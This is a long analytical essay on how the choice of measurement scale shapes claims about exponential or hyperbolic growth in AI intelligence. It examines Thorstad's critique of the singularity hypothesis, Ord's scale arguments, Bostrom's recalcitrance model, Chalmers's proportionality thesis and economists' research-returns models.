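Returns to computing power still diminish when Elo ratings are converted to odds. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by 4.0, so the odds rise roughly as the 0.6th power of computing power. The team behind the chess computer Deep Blue planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, which would make the odds rise roughly as the square root of speed. The conversion to odds is less reliable for the Go figure, because Thompson and colleagues inferred many ratings from players'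 ranks and handicaps. Even 0.6 may overstate the effect of computing power, since programs that used more of it were usually newer and had better algorithms.

Thorstad's further conclusion doesn't follow. He argues that if intelligence grows sublinearly (less than proportionally) with computing power, then exponential growth in intelligence requires super-exponential growth in computing power. This is true if intelligence rises as the logarithm of computing power, but not if it rises as computing power raised to an exponent such as 0.6. In that case, doubling the odds every year would require computing power to grow about 3.1-fold each year, which is still exponential. Both relationships are sublinear, and the chess data fit either one, depending on whether skill is measured in Elo or odds.

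Thorstad adds, "And hyperbolic growth? Don't ask". Whether growth is hyperbolic also depends on the scale. If intelligence is computing power raised to a fixed positive exponent, hyperbolic growth in one produces hyperbolic growth in the other. If intelligence is the logarithm of computing power and grows as 1/(t* − t), computing power has to grow as e^(1/(t* − t)). It would reach infinity on the same date but be far larger before then. When intelligence reached 100, computing power would have to be e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

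Thorstad's other example is the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He asks anyone who accepts such a figure to explain what notion of intelligence makes it true and how that notion supports the singularity hypothesis. In particular, they would need to explain why more intelligence would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and why we should credit agents a few orders of magnitude more intelligent than us with godlike powers.

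The hyperbolic claim does not require intelligence to be proportional to transistors, so a believer can reject that premise. On the chess figures, 33 million times the computing power would add about 1,800 Elo points and multiply the odds of winning by about 35,000. All three numbers could describe the same progress, and none of them necessarily measures the gain in intelligence.

But the two requests still need an answer, because it is too easy to find a scale on which past progress was exponential. Replacing A with 10^A turns any straight line into an exponential. The resulting number matters only if it is connected to what systems can do, such as designing better AI. Ord's point also weakens the claim Thorstad attacks, because if "only linear" depends on an optional choice of scale, so do "exponential" and "a thousand times more intelligent than a human".

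### What a change of scale cannot alter

Some statements about growth hold on a wide range of scales. Taking logarithms is a drastic change, and it affects the main growth laws as follows:

| A | Logarithm of A |
|---|---|
| e^t, exponential | t, linear |
| e^(t²), super-exponential | t², slower than exponential |
| e^(e^t), double exponential | e^t, exponential |
| 1/(1 − t), hyperbolic, infinite at t = 1 | −log(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 |

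Taking the logarithm turns each of the first three growth laws into a slower one, and the second is no longer super-exponential. The singularity in the last row stays at t = 1. The base-10 logarithm of A passes 50 when A passes 10⁵⁰, which happens before t = 1 because A goes to infinity there, and the same is true of every other level. But the logarithm can stay small until very late. At t = 0.999, A has risen from 1 to 1,000, while its base-10 logarithm is only 3.

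Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same date. So the blow-up condition, which tests whether a growth law reaches infinity at a finite date, gives the same result for both, even though their equations look different.

The growth exponent is less stable. If A follows dA/dt = kA^p and B = A^m, with m positive, then B's growth exponent is 1 + (p − 1)/m. When p is 2, squaring A lowers the exponent to 1.5 and taking its square root raises it to 3. All three exponents are above 1, so growth is hyperbolic on each of these scales even though the exponent differs.

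When improvement happens in steps, a singularity depends even less on the choice of scale. Under Ord's theorem, it requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the improvements to add up to infinity. A clock is enough to measure the generation times, and Stevens classifies periods of time as a ratio scale. The improvements require a measure of capability, but any two similar measures will give the same answer about whether capability grows without bound.

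This doesn't help with finite multiples, which depend on the scale. If A rises from 10 to 10,000, it increases a thousandfold, but its base-10 logarithm increases only fourfold, from 1 to 4. So even if we established that growth was heading for a singularity, we would still have no scale-free way to state how far beyond humans AI was on a given date.

### Singularities produced by the measure

If one measure has a ceiling and another doesn't, they aren't similar, and a singularity can appear in one but not the other. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916. It had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, an artefact of the coordinates he had used, whereas the one at the centre was an essential singularity,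 which does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures. Suppose that a system's reliability, the share of tasks it completes without a mistake, rises in a straight line from 0% at t = 0 to 100% at t = 1. At time t it fails on a share 1 − t of its tasks, so it averages one failure in every 1/(1 − t) tasks. If each task takes one unit of working time, this is also its mean time between failures:

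| t | Reliability | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100% | Infinite |

If M is the mean time between failures, then dM/dt = M², so M grows hyperbolically with a growth exponent of 2, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. At t = 1 the system only stops making mistakes on one kind of task, but an observer who had only this column would see perfect evidence of an explosion.

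The accuracy of weather forecasts could reach a singularity in the same way. According to Thompson and colleagues, the US weather agency's average error three days ahead was 3.0°F in 2017, and its computing power had been growing by 48% a year. If that growth and the trend in the table of five fields both continued, the error would reach zero around 2070, and "accuracy", defined as 1 divided by the error, would become infinite. The trends can't continue that far, but even if they did, the only result would be perfect temperature forecasts three days ahead.

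METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing each hour of work without a fatal mistake, and this chance rises by one percentage point a month. Its 50% horizon starts at 6.6 hours and reaches 13.5 hours after 5 months, 27 hours after 7.5 months, and 55 hours after 8.75 months. After 10 months, it is infinite. The doubling time keeps halving even though reliability improves at a steady rate. A shrinking doubling time for the horizon is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that AI progress is making further progress faster.

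This example simplifies the problem. METR's curve isn't based on a fixed chance of failure per hour, and Ord describes the horizon only as "somewhat like" a mean time between failures. Many real systems also never get rid of their last few failures. Ord adds that even a true singularity in the horizon would be unlikely to drive self-improvement, because the horizon measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works. A longer horizon need not shorten the time it takes to build the next system.

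Finding another measure that stays finite isn't enough, however, because we can always put a ceiling on a measure, for example by replacing A with A/(1 + A), which never exceeds 1. A better test is whether the state the formula reaches at t* is possible. An infinite mean time between failures is harmless, because a system could exist that never fails at a certain kind of task. But a formula that predicts a computer with infinite memory must break down before t*, since no such computer is possible.

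### The main AI measures by type of scale

Several of the AI measures do have ratio scales, but "twice as much" means something different on each of them.

| Measure | Type of scale | What "twice as much" means |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | Ordinal, perhaps close to interval near the average | Nothing |
| Elo rating | Interval | Nothing, though 400 more points means ten times the odds |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Interval | Nothing |
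| ARC-AGI-3, score for one level | Ratio up to the cap | About 1.4 times as efficient in actions |
| Legg-Hutter score | Ratio, for a given reference machine | Twice the weighted average reward |
| METR's time horizon | Ratio | Tasks that take people twice as long |
| Effective compute or research labour | Ratio | Twice the computation, or twice as many workers |

The ratio scales are based on counting or timing something, such as actions, hours or computations, so they have a natural zero. But a tenfold increase in hours doesn't imply a tenfold increase in intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 scores don't even preserve the multiples in what is counted, because the foundation squares the efficiency for each level.

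The Epoch index comes closer to measuring ability directly, but its zero is arbitrary. It belongs to a family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, which assumes that all test questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. Wright writes in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* that Rasch measurement aims to produce an interval scale.

An Elo lead converts into a single multiple for each pair of players, but a lead on the Epoch index converts into a multiple that depends on the benchmark. Under the index's formula, the odds that correspond to an expected score (the score divided by its distance from 100%) are e^(α(C − D)). A system with a 2-point lead therefore has 7.4 times the other system's odds on a benchmark where α is 1, but only 2.7 times where α is 0.5. Choosing among these multiples brings back the problem of how to weight different abilities.

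### Whether any scale is privileged

Physicists have a reason to prefer kelvins to degrees Celsius when they talk about multiples. At constant pressure, the volume of a thin gas is proportional to its temperature in kelvins, so doubling that temperature doubles the volume, which isn't true in Celsius. A scale for intelligence might be justified in the same way, by having a simple relationship with something else we care about. Ord leaves open whether there is any fact about which measure of AI is the natural one.

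Stevens also accepted ratio scales based on people's direct judgments. In his work on loudness, listeners judged how many times louder one tone was than another, and he thought the results were consistent enough to count as ratios. People could try to judge intelligence this way, but they have to infer it from performance, whereas they can hear a tone directly. They would first have to solve the original problem of deciding which performances to compare and how.

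Research output is the most relevant thing to predict for the hyperbolic claim. Suppose that AI systems with scores of 100, 110 and 120 on some interval scale produce 1, 2 and 4 units of AI research a month. Output then doubles with every ten points, so if we measure ability as 2^(score/10), output is proportional to ability, and steady gains in the score mean exponential growth. If the same systems produced 1, 1.1 and 1.2 units instead, output would be proportional to the score itself, and steady gains would mean linear growth. Measurements could decide between these two cases, but arguments about the word "intelligence" cannot.

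Research output needs its own scale, though. If one unit of research doubles the efficiency of AI software, it isn't obvious whether the next doubling should count as one unit or two. Timing different researchers on the same project avoids this problem, because speed has a ratio scale. If a typical human researcher scores 1, a system that scores 1,000 would finish in a day what takes the person almost three years. That multiple would apply only to the kinds of projects that had been timed, and there would be no multiple for a project the person could never finish.

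## What "orders of magnitude beyond human" could mean

Timing a machine and a person on the same project shows exactly how many times faster one is than the other. Writers who expect AI to exceed people by orders of magnitude often mean something broader than speed, but few say what they are measuring.

### The sizes that authors have asserted

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel give the most definite figure in their essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), which reappeared as a book chapter (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2012). They write 1H for human-level general intelligence and are mainly interested in growth from there to 100H or 1,000H.

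Nobody could measure anything with H, although it looks like a unit. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that no existing measure of general intelligence is precise, objective and extensible far beyond the human range, so they rely on common sense. Their examples concern the rate of discovery. In one, an AI scientist in a 1,000H world could go from school physics to inventing relativity in a single day, if the whole factor of 1,000 were speed of thought. (Einstein took nearly nine years after leaving school, which would be a little over three days at that speed.) By the end of the essay, they mean an increase in speed of thought, perhaps with some added "depth of thought".

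Loosemore and Goertzel also switch between comparing a machine with one person and with everybody. They say a 1,000H machine might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in one year, if experiments don't slow it down. But a machine that works a thousand times as fast as one scientist adds the labour of a thousand scientists, an increase of 0.01% if the world has ten million researchers. They expect people to copy such machines in large numbers, but then the result depends on the number of machines as well as the intelligence of each one.

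They are also flexible about timing and would call even a century-long climb to 1,000H "an explosion of sorts". A comment published with the 2012 chapter objects that reaching 100H in a short time "seems quite a stretch", and that nobody has defined how short that time should be.

Chalmers gives no unit when he describes a machine that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Elsewhere he allows for a fixed multiple of human intelligence ("100 times, say"), provided that multiple would reasonably count as superintelligence on the measure used. The number depends on the measure, so we can't judge the size of the gap from it until someone chooses one. He also doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a 1,000H machine whose whole advantage was speed would meet Loosemore and Goertzel's standard but be no more intelligent than a person by his.

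LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes superintelligence as a mind orders of magnitude "more powerful" than a human's, which leaves the kind of power unspecified.

### Why a mouse is not a thousandth of a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million, a ratio of roughly 1,200. Someone might therefore read Chalmers's comparison as a gap of about three orders of magnitude. Loosemore and Goertzel also compare people with mice but don't quantify the gap.

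Neuron count measures the size of a brain. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but few people would call it three times as intelligent. The most intelligent human and an average one have roughly the same number, so neuron count can't explain the gap at the top of Chalmers's comparison either.

A person has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, but comparing their performance doesn't produce the same ratio. For algebra the ratio is infinite or undefined, because a mouse can't do any, and neither can 1,200 mice together. A mouse is probably better than a person at finding food by smell in the dark.

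### Five readings that have exact meanings

Some interpretations of "a thousand times" do have exact meanings, because they rest on counting or timing something:

| Reading | What someone compares | Example of a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time to finish the same work | Three years of work in about a day |
| Number of workers | People whose separate jobs the system can do | A system that replaces 1,000 people |
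| Length of task | Task length at a fixed success rate | From a week of work to 20 years of work |
| Cost per task | Cost of work of the same quality | A $1,000 report for $1 |
| Size of group matched | People cooperating on one problem | A system that equals a team of 1,000 |

Some of these multiples are easy to achieve even when they are defined exactly. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can already take in several books in seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words. If a model takes in three such books in ten seconds, it is about 7,000 times as fast at reading, though not necessarily at understanding them. A speed multiple therefore has to specify the kind of work and the standard of quality.

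Hardware speed is also different from speed of thought. A processor's clock ticks about ten million times as often as a neuron can fire, but the processor may need many ticks to do what a network of neurons does in one step. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ could run 100 to 1,000 human-level systems at human speed, if its software were as efficient as the brain. It could run one system at 100 to 1,000 times human speed only if the calculations for each thought could be spread across the whole machine.

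The number of workers a machine can replace depends on how many hours each person works. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, a machine that runs at human speed day and night does the work of 4.4 people, and a thousand copies would do the work of about 4,400.

"Orders of magnitude beyond human" could refer to the length of task a system can complete, which is what METR's time horizon measures. A system could have a thousandfold advantage in this sense entirely because it makes fewer fatal mistakes, even if it works at human speed.

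Of the possible readings of "orders of magnitude beyond human", cost is the easiest to separate from intelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, through better hardware and more efficient algorithms. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Costs would fall a thousandfold every five years even if the best AI systems became no more capable. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar scenario, Cognitive Industrialization, in which the intellectual work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. They think this is highly plausible even on a pessimistic view of further breakthroughs, though they warn that more advanced systems might need much more computation.

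### DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues make the fifth reading concrete by setting a threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. It should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

Ten thousand experts working for ten years supply 100,000 expert-years of labour. A system that does the same job in one year therefore works at least 100,000 times as fast as one expert. With 50,000 experts, the figure is 500,000.

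Genewein and colleagues limit the experts in this comparison to the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and would keep moving the threshold. Without this cut-off, people could in principle match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task.

The multiple of 100,000 is a multiple of expert labour, so it doesn't give the ratio of an ASI's intelligence to a typical human's. A typical human might never solve the problem. The multiple also applies only to tasks where a large group is useful. On other tasks, Genewein and colleagues compare the ASI with the best individual. To count as an ASI, a system would have to pass the test on virtually all tasks, so one that did 100,000 times as much work on most of them but failed at the rest would not qualify.

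They also consider defining an ASI as a system whose performance would be virtually unchanged if a large group of people were added to it. This definition doesn't require choosing a multiple of human performance. They regard it as a higher bar, potentially much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that correspond to some of these readings. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, a problem it might partly avoid by being tiny or living in a virtual environment. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work they can divide and do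 in parallel. People could improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice.

If "orders of magnitude" refers to speed, it directly measures a speed superintelligence. The number of workers and the size of the group they can match both describe a collective superintelligence, although better organisation can let the same number of workers match a larger group. Cost affects how large a collective someone can afford. Task length doesn't correspond neatly to any of the three kinds of superintelligence, because a system can handle longer tasks by becoming more reliable, without becoming faster, more numerous or able to do anything new.

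The quality of a machine's intelligence is hard to express as a multiple of a human's because there is often no human result to compare it with. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". If a machine solves a problem in a week and a person never solves it, the ratio of their times is infinite. If the machine solves another problem in a week and a person takes two weeks, the ratio is 2. The average of the two ratios is infinite however little weight the first problem has.

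In principle, though, a person with enough paper could carry out every step of any computer program by hand. Suppose a program solves a problem in an hour on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 100 billion years, so the ratio between the two times is finite, at 10¹⁵. But this method measures only the speed of following instructions. By this measure, an ordinary phone is billions of times as intelligent as its owner. The method also treats the solution as the person's, when it came from whoever wrote the program.

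Differences in quality could still be the most important ones. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, rather than just faster, even if we can't say exactly why. A mouse that thought a thousand times faster presumably still couldn't learn algebra.

### Converting one multiple into another

A system that exceeds humans by a factor of 1,000 in one sense rarely does so in another. Parallel workers duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results, so a thousand researchers don't finish a project a thousand times faster than one. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of asking nine women to produce a baby in one month. They expect this to limit AI research less, because it divides into many separate problems.

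The size of the loss depends on how quickly speed rises with the number of workers, N:

| Research speed grows as | Speed-up from 1,000 copies | Copies needed for a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| N^(3/4) | 178 | 10,000 |
| √N | 32 | 1 million |
| N^(1/4) | 5.6 | 1 trillion |

These rules apply to DeepMind's threshold too. If speed grows as the square root of the number of workers, 10,000 experts work 100 times as fast as one. A system ten times as fast as the group is then 1,000 times as fast as one expert. Matching that speed would take a million human-level AI workers, if they were organised no better than the experts. The system is therefore 1,000 times beyond an expert in speed, 100,000 times in the labour it replaces, and a million times in the number of parallel workers needed to match it.

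More computing power also converts into different multiples on different problems. Suppose that a system can just handle a problem of size 50, and then gets a thousand times as much computing power:

| Work required for size n | Largest size it can now handle |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 50,000 |
| Proportional to n² | 1,581 |
| Proportional to n³ | 500 |
| Proportional to 2ⁿ | 60 |

In the last row, the system might be searching every combination of n yes-or-no choices. Each additional choice doubles the search, so a thousandfold increase in computing power would add only about ten choices, and a billionfold increase would add only about 30.

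Whether a gain is small also depends on how we measure it. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need roughly a thousand times the computing power to look one more move ahead for each player. Yet on the trend for chess programs in the last section, the same increase in computing power multiplies the odds of winning by about 65.

A similar conversion links Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity, G, to H, the capacity people care about. In one of his examples, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If each generation of AI has 10% more G than the last, G rises a hundredfold after 49 generations, but H does so only after 73.

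### How much room there is above the human level

People can already do some tasks perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe. In checkers, programs can play well enough never to lose, so no future system will beat them.

Chess and Go are different because perfect play is out of reach in practice. Hutter notes that a program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end of the game. He thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build such a machine for chess, but probably not for Go. He says it is easy to design a game that would defeat a computer made from everything within our reach. The real world is much richer than chess, possibly without limit, so we can infer little about the general ceiling on intelligence from the ceiling in one game.

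If people were close to a general ceiling on intelligence, machines could surpass us only in speed and information. Outsiders could then record a society of such machines and follow it in slow motion. Hutter thinks it unlikely that we are near the ceiling, since he sees no good reason why humans should be near the top of even the biological scale. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support only the conclusion that there is some room above us, not room for a factor of 1,000.

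#### Prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If forecast errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times as accurately extends the forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by 40 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in the finest details grow faster. A more intelligent forecaster might make better use of the same measurements, but can't recover information the measurements don't contain.

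*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has real limits, but concludes that in practice they do little to restrict what AI could do. This seems right for most purposes, since an AI system could be far better than people at engineering or strategy without being able to forecast next year's weather. The limits do matter to the claim about *general* intelligence, because they prevent some abilities from rising a thousandfold along with the others.

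#### Computation

Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits on computers, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Rough calculations suggest that neither rules out a thousandfold advantage over the brain. Light travels about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, so a machine about 375 metres across could think a thousand times as fast as a brain without signal delays taking up a larger share of its thinking time. Loosemore and Goertzel conservatively estimate that replacing nerve signals with electronic ones would also give a speed-up of 1,000 times.

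A machine at room temperature using the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each calculation erases a thousand bits, its maximum rate would be 700 to 7,000 times the brain's estimated rate. A machine can also use much more than 20 watts.

The difficulty of the problems themselves is a more serious obstacle. If solving a problem requires an exponential search, no amount of intelligence makes that search short. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often describe only the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation. For example, people plan delivery routes every day without finding the best possible ones.

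#### Data and experiments

Some information has to come from the world, which runs in real time. Genewein and colleagues give living organisms, economies and societies as examples of systems that researchers may be unable to simulate accurately enough. If a medical study has to follow patients for five years, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait five years.

Even a little waiting can remove most of a speed advantage. Suppose a project's time is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 10.09% of its original time, so it runs only 9.9 times as fast. If waiting is 1% of the original time, the project runs 91 times as fast.

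Loosemore and Goertzel reply that a more intelligent experimenter might not have to wait as long. Instead of watching a silicon crystal grow, for example, an AI system might get the same information from clever experiments on a tiny scale. They also argue that laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments were also already running as fast as possible. With twice as many scientists, they argue, someone would surely find faster methods.

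This is a good argument that experiments could be faster than they are now, but it doesn't show that they could be a hundred or a thousand times faster. They acknowledge that the evidence that staff are scarcer than experimental time is anecdotal. The potential speedup probably varies by field. A mathematician needs few experiments, while someone testing whether a treatment prevents dementia may need decades.

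Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether an ASI could achieve a particular goal, such as "curing" ageing. A goal might be impossible for any system, or people might already be close to achieving it.

### Whether more labour would matter as much as more intelligence

The commenter who preferred counting researcher-years to measuring intelligence thought that orders of magnitude more intellectual labour might matter nearly as much in practice as greater intelligence. This is mostly convincing, but it works only if the comparison is with the labour of all humanity. A company with 10,000 employees already does four orders of magnitude more work than one person, and people don't think large companies bring human history to an end.

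If AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour as all the world's researchers, research would go about 32 times as fast under the square-root rule, which allows for heavy losses from working in parallel. A century's worth of research would take a little over three years. Chalmers thinks that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

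History gives some support to this view. People 50,000 years ago probably had much the same brains as we do, but they couldn't make computer chips. We can, largely because generations of people have recorded what they learned and divided up the work. Enough human-level labour, well organised, can evidently produce results far beyond what any individual could achieve alone.

On other tasks, large numbers of thinkers are a poor substitute for greater ability. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Better organisation might have helped his opponents, but a game like this depends more on finding the best move than on how much thought goes into it. The same could be true of some scientific problems, if solving them takes an idea that no human-level researcher would have.

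Even a modest advantage in intelligence may matter. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. If that is right, machines with a modest advantage over the best human researchers might achieve things that a thousand times as many average people could not. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would then have reason to worry well before the gap reached even one order of magnitude on any measure.

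## Whether self-improvement would produce hyperbolic growth

Better AI systems would presumably do better AI research, but growth would be hyperbolic only if each improvement sped up later ones by enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding them. Chalmers, Bostrom and a group of economists have each derived explosive growth from a different assumption about this balance.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

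Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

Chalmers's argument gives exponential growth in the number of generations, which isn't necessarily hyperbolic growth in time. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last and took six months, a thousandfold rise would take 73 generations, or more than 36 years. Chalmers would also have to assume that the generations shorten quickly enough to make the growth hyperbolic.

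The thesis also has to remain true for a long time. Suppose each percentage gain is nine tenths of the one before, so the gains are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is more than 2.65 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3% and 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number), intelligence has no ceiling but takes about 620 generations to double.

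Chalmers's evidence is his comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He accepts that the thesis may have held then, but denies that it will continue to hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also objects that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid this objection by talking only about design ability, his self-amplifying capacity G. But then the example has to show that a small advantage in design ability produced a machine with much more design ability. Turing's advantage may not have been small, and his machines arguably had no design ability. Thorstad seems right that the example gives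 almost no support to the thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the problem into two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, that people and machines apply to improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Intelligence grows quickly if optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low.

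In Bostrom's hyperbolic example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The following equation reproduces these figures:

dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with I = 1 at the start and k = 0.693/18 per month

Inside the bracket, 1 is the constant effort that people supply and I is the effort that the system supplies, so the two contribute equally at the start. The I outside the bracket comes from setting recalcitrance to 1/I, which makes each unit of intelligence easier to add than the last. The value of k means that people working alone would double I every 18 months. The solution is

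2I/(1 + I) = 2^(t/18)

where t is in months. When I is 2, the left side is 4/3, which gives 7.5 months. When I is 1,000, t is 17.97 months. As I goes to infinity, the left side approaches 2 and t approaches 18.

Nearly all the explosiveness comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. Keeping the same starting speed and changing only that assumption gives very different results:

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to rise a thousandfold |
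|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is a computer emulation of a brain, engineers could quickly simplify it to make it run faster. They could also give a system more to read or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough, and notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns for brain emulations. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold in general reasoning and then rapidly improve itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

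### What the history of computer chips implies

To justify recalcitrance of 1/I, Bostrom supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and software advances. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so if the effort stays constant, the effort per unit must fall as 1/I.

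Thorstad answers that the research effort behind chip improvements was far from constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, so Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth.

However, the eighteenfold figure is effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is effort per unit. With a doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If 18 times the effort produced three million times as many units in the same time, effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000, so recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.8. If a system's own effort is proportional to I, the growth exponent p is then 1.8 instead of 2, and growth is still hyperbolic.

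Thorstad's other objection, that chip capacity isn't intelligence, is stronger. If each doubling of capacity adds one unit of intelligence, the effort needed to double capacity is also the effort needed to add a unit of intelligence, so recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold. Growth would then be slower than exponential, as he says. The history of chips therefore supports Bostrom's hyperbola only if a machine's contribution to research rises roughly in proportion to its computing capacity, rather than to the logarithm of that capacity.

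### The economists' research-returns model

The economists' model avoids this problem by not measuring intelligence. Charles Jones introduced its central equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the application to AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The two exponents represent different obstacles:

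- λ (lambda) measures how much is lost to duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, growth is slower than exponential. But more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Ord writes the amount of AI labour as L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into the equation gives

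dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the standard power law with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. It gives hyperbolic growth when λ exceeds β.

Economists often express the same condition as a returns ratio, r = λ/β. The percentage growth rate of efficiency, A, is δL^λ A^(−β), so each time A doubles, labour must double β/λ times to keep that rate constant. Equivalently, each doubling of labour supports r doublings of A at a constant growth rate. Doubling A also doubles AI labour. Growth therefore accelerates if r is above 1, because labour has increased by more than is needed to keep the rate constant, and slows if r is below 1.

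If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then p is 1.1 and r is 1.2. The following table compares this example with three others, measuring time in multiples of the first doubling:

| λ | β | r | p | Time for a thousandfold rise | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 13.9 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

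If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold rise takes about seven years when r is 0.86 and a little under four when r is 1.2. Growth slows in the first case and accelerates toward infinity in the second, but the practical difference is modest for the first few doublings.

Growth accelerates when the ratio r is above 1, and how sharply it accelerates depends on β as well as r. A λ of 0.06 and a β of 0.05 also give an r of 1.2, but because p − 1 = β(r − 1), p is only 1.01.

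Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend a model of this kind in *Rebooting the Singularity*, their reply to Thorstad and other critics. By default, they assume that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. One critic objected that a thousand copies of a system are not like a thousand different scientists, because the copies share training and blind spots, and science depends on disagreement. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining copies of Ava, a talented researcher. The copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that hires many more people has to accept less and less talented ones.

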